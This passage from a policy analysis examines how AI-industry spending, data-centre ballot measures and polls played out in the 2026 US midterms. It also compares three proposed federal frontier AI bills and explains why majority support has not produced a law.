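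This is weaker evidence about AI than it looks. *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White, 2026) attributes about $170 million of the $250 million to cryptocurrency groups, which leaves roughly $80 million for AI groups. The most expensive defeat was in Ohio, where the cryptocurrency industry spent $64 million opposing the Democrat Sherrod Brown, who won his Senate race. The $80 million may also include money from both sides of the regulation debate, since Anthropic helped fund Public First Action, which supports safeguards.

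Stan (2026), in *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*, looks at the AI groups separately and reports that most of the Republicans they backed lost. Public First, which had an interest in that interpretation, called the results "a crushing blow to the AI industry's anti-regulatory efforts". But Republicans did badly overall, so many of these candidates might have lost regardless of their own or their donors' views on AI. The industries' super PACs also backed candidates who were certain to win, as White points out, and those candidates will sit in Congress too.

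The industry's spending does show that it noticed public opinion. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) reports that by late October the industry's super PACs were changing tactics because of a backlash from both parties. Candidates noticed too. Andrew Mamo, who advises Democratic campaigns, said in the Newsweek discussion that Greg Abbott, the Republican governor of Texas, and Josh Shapiro, the Democratic governor of Pennsylvania, both became more sceptical of data centres as the election approached. Abbott lost and Shapiro won, so the change had no obvious effect on either result.

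Exit polls offer the most direct evidence of how opinions and votes were related, but the published results are about data centres, not AI safety. Data centres were a major factor for more than half of voters, but not the most important one, according to CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026). Most people who opposed having one in their community voted for Democrats. Most Republicans also opposed having one, but they still voted mainly for Republican candidates.

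In Ohio, where data centres were a campaign issue, CBS News (2026) found that opponents of a local data centre voted for Brown, as did younger voters, independents and people who thought the economy was bad. An exit poll can't separate these influences, and many of the opponents would have voted for a Democrat anyway.

### The votes against data centres

On the same day, voters decided 41 local contests over data centres, and opponents of development won 40. Voters approved 27 measures that restricted data centres or expressed opposition to them, and rejected 13 that would have helped developers build. The exception was Harwood, North Dakota, where voters rejected a proposal to require a review of data centres and other developments.

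These results are strong evidence that people don't want data centres nearby, but poor evidence of what they think about AI safety. Mills lists electricity bills, water consumption and environmental harm among the objections. Keeping a data centre out of a town doesn't make a model safer, because the company can train it somewhere else. Someone who wants the United States to develop AI as fast as possible might still vote against a data centre near their home.

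The June survey by Echelon Insights helps to separate objections to AI from objections to data centres. It asked the same voters about several kinds of development in their community. Of these voters, 62% opposed a data centre for AI, 57% opposed a nuclear power plant, and 53% opposed a data centre for services such as web searches and video streaming. Mentioning AI therefore added nine points to the opposition, but more than half of voters objected to a data centre even when it had another purpose. Most also believed that data centres strain the power grid too much (78%) and use too much local water (74%).

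General unease about AI probably had some effect. Nathaniel Persily, a law professor at Stanford University, thought it affected how people saw the buildings, though he didn't consider their practical objections irrational. Mamo heard from voters who felt the world was "spinning faster" and slipping out of their control. That feeling resembles the wish for a slower pace in Quinnipiac's September poll, but it is very different from a demand for safety tests.

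### Three federal proposals

As of 4 December 2026, members of Congress had put forward three major proposals to regulate frontier AI, according to the AI policy publication Transformer in *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026). All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of AI models and let the government block dangerous ones. None would override stronger state laws. They differ in what else they would do:

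- **FRONTIER Act.** The revised bill from Lori Trahan, a Democratic representative from Massachusetts, sets no binding federal safety standards.
- **MONITOR Act.** Adam Schiff, a Democratic senator from California, would require companies to get approval before they release an advanced model.
- **SAFE AI Act.** This discussion draft, which has one Republican backer, would place government evaluators inside AI companies. It would also make developers liable when their models take unintended actions that harm others, and let the government limit how fast capabilities grow. Most of its measures would take 18 months to start.

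The MONITOR Act probably comes closest to the independent standards that 86% of Quinnipiac's respondents supported despite a possible slowdown. A company that needs approval has to satisfy an outside body, and waiting could delay a release. The FRONTIER Act would let the government stop a dangerous model, but without binding standards a company wouldn't know in advance what it had to achieve.

The SAFE AI Act goes further than the question about standards. It would limit the growth of capabilities, which is closer to the slowdown that 47% of the same sample chose. Its evaluators would also see models before release, when accidents like the Hugging Face breach can happen. Under its liability rule, OpenAI might have had to pay for the damage. But if Congress passed the draft in January 2027, most of it would not apply until mid-2028, long after the six to twelve months in which Amodei feared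 a catastrophe.

None of the three exactly matches the poll question, because "independent" can mean independent of the government as well as of the companies. A regulator in the Commerce Department would answer to a secretary whom the president can dismiss. In Gallup's 2025 survey, more people wanted independent experts to test AI than wanted the government to do it. Some of the 86% might therefore hesitate to support a bill that gave the final decision to officials under Trump or any other president they distrust.

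### Why a large majority has not produced a law

Congress has failed to pass laws supported by larger majorities than the 81% in the Quinnipiac poll. In 2013, about nine in ten voters supported background checks for all gun buyers. That April, 54 senators voted to extend the checks to gun shows and online sales, six short of the 60 they needed. The senators who voted no opposed a policy that most of their own voters liked, but few of those voters would have switched to another candidate over it.

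AI legislation faces the same obstacle in the Senate, where most bills need 60 votes to end debate. The president also opposes binding rules and can veto them. Overriding a veto takes a two-thirds vote in each chamber, which would require many Republican votes. The Democratic majority elected in November takes office on 3 January 2027. Any bill that Congress hasn't passed by then lapses, and its sponsors have to reintroduce it.

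Legislators who agree that AI needs rules disagree about whether a federal law should replace state laws. The White House and much of the industry want a federal law mainly because it could do so, but the three proposals would leave stronger state laws in place. Companies would get a new regulator on top of the old ones, which gives them a good reason to oppose the proposals. Adding preemption might win over some Republicans, but it would lose supporters who trust California more than Congress. Bipartisan Senate talks stalled in September, which shows how hard it is to reach a compromise even with public support.

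The companies also care about each clause far more than the average voter does. In *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965), the economist Mancur Olson argued that a small group whose members each have a lot at stake organises more easily than a large group whose members each have a little. A one-month delay could cost an AI company a great deal of money, so the company will pay people to follow a bill line by line, while most of the 81% will never hear of it. Nick Penniman, who runs the political reform group Issue One, summed up the industry's message to politicians as "You can regulate us", followed by "but don't really."

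The voluntary agreement of 29 September makes delay easier to defend for legislators who don't want to vote for binding rules. They can say that companies have already accepted outside audits and that Congress should wait to see whether the audits work. Voters who follow the subject only loosely may think these audits sound like the independent standards in Quinnipiac's question.

Public opinion has probably affected attempts to remove rules more than attempts to create them. The obstacles that stop a federal safety law also stop a federal ban on state regulation, such as the one the Senate rejected in 2025. California and New York could then go ahead with their own laws. Both states acted before the Quinnipiac poll, but Gallup had already found a majority of the same size.

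Voters might still punish inaction if they came to care more about AI. Mills reports that, after the election, people in Cygnal's poll placed AI companies and data centres alongside health insurers and drug companies as industries that Democrats should crack down on. Congress eventually passed a narrower gun law, with stricter checks on buyers under 21, in 2022, a month after a gunman killed 19 children and two teachers at a school in Uvalde, Texas.
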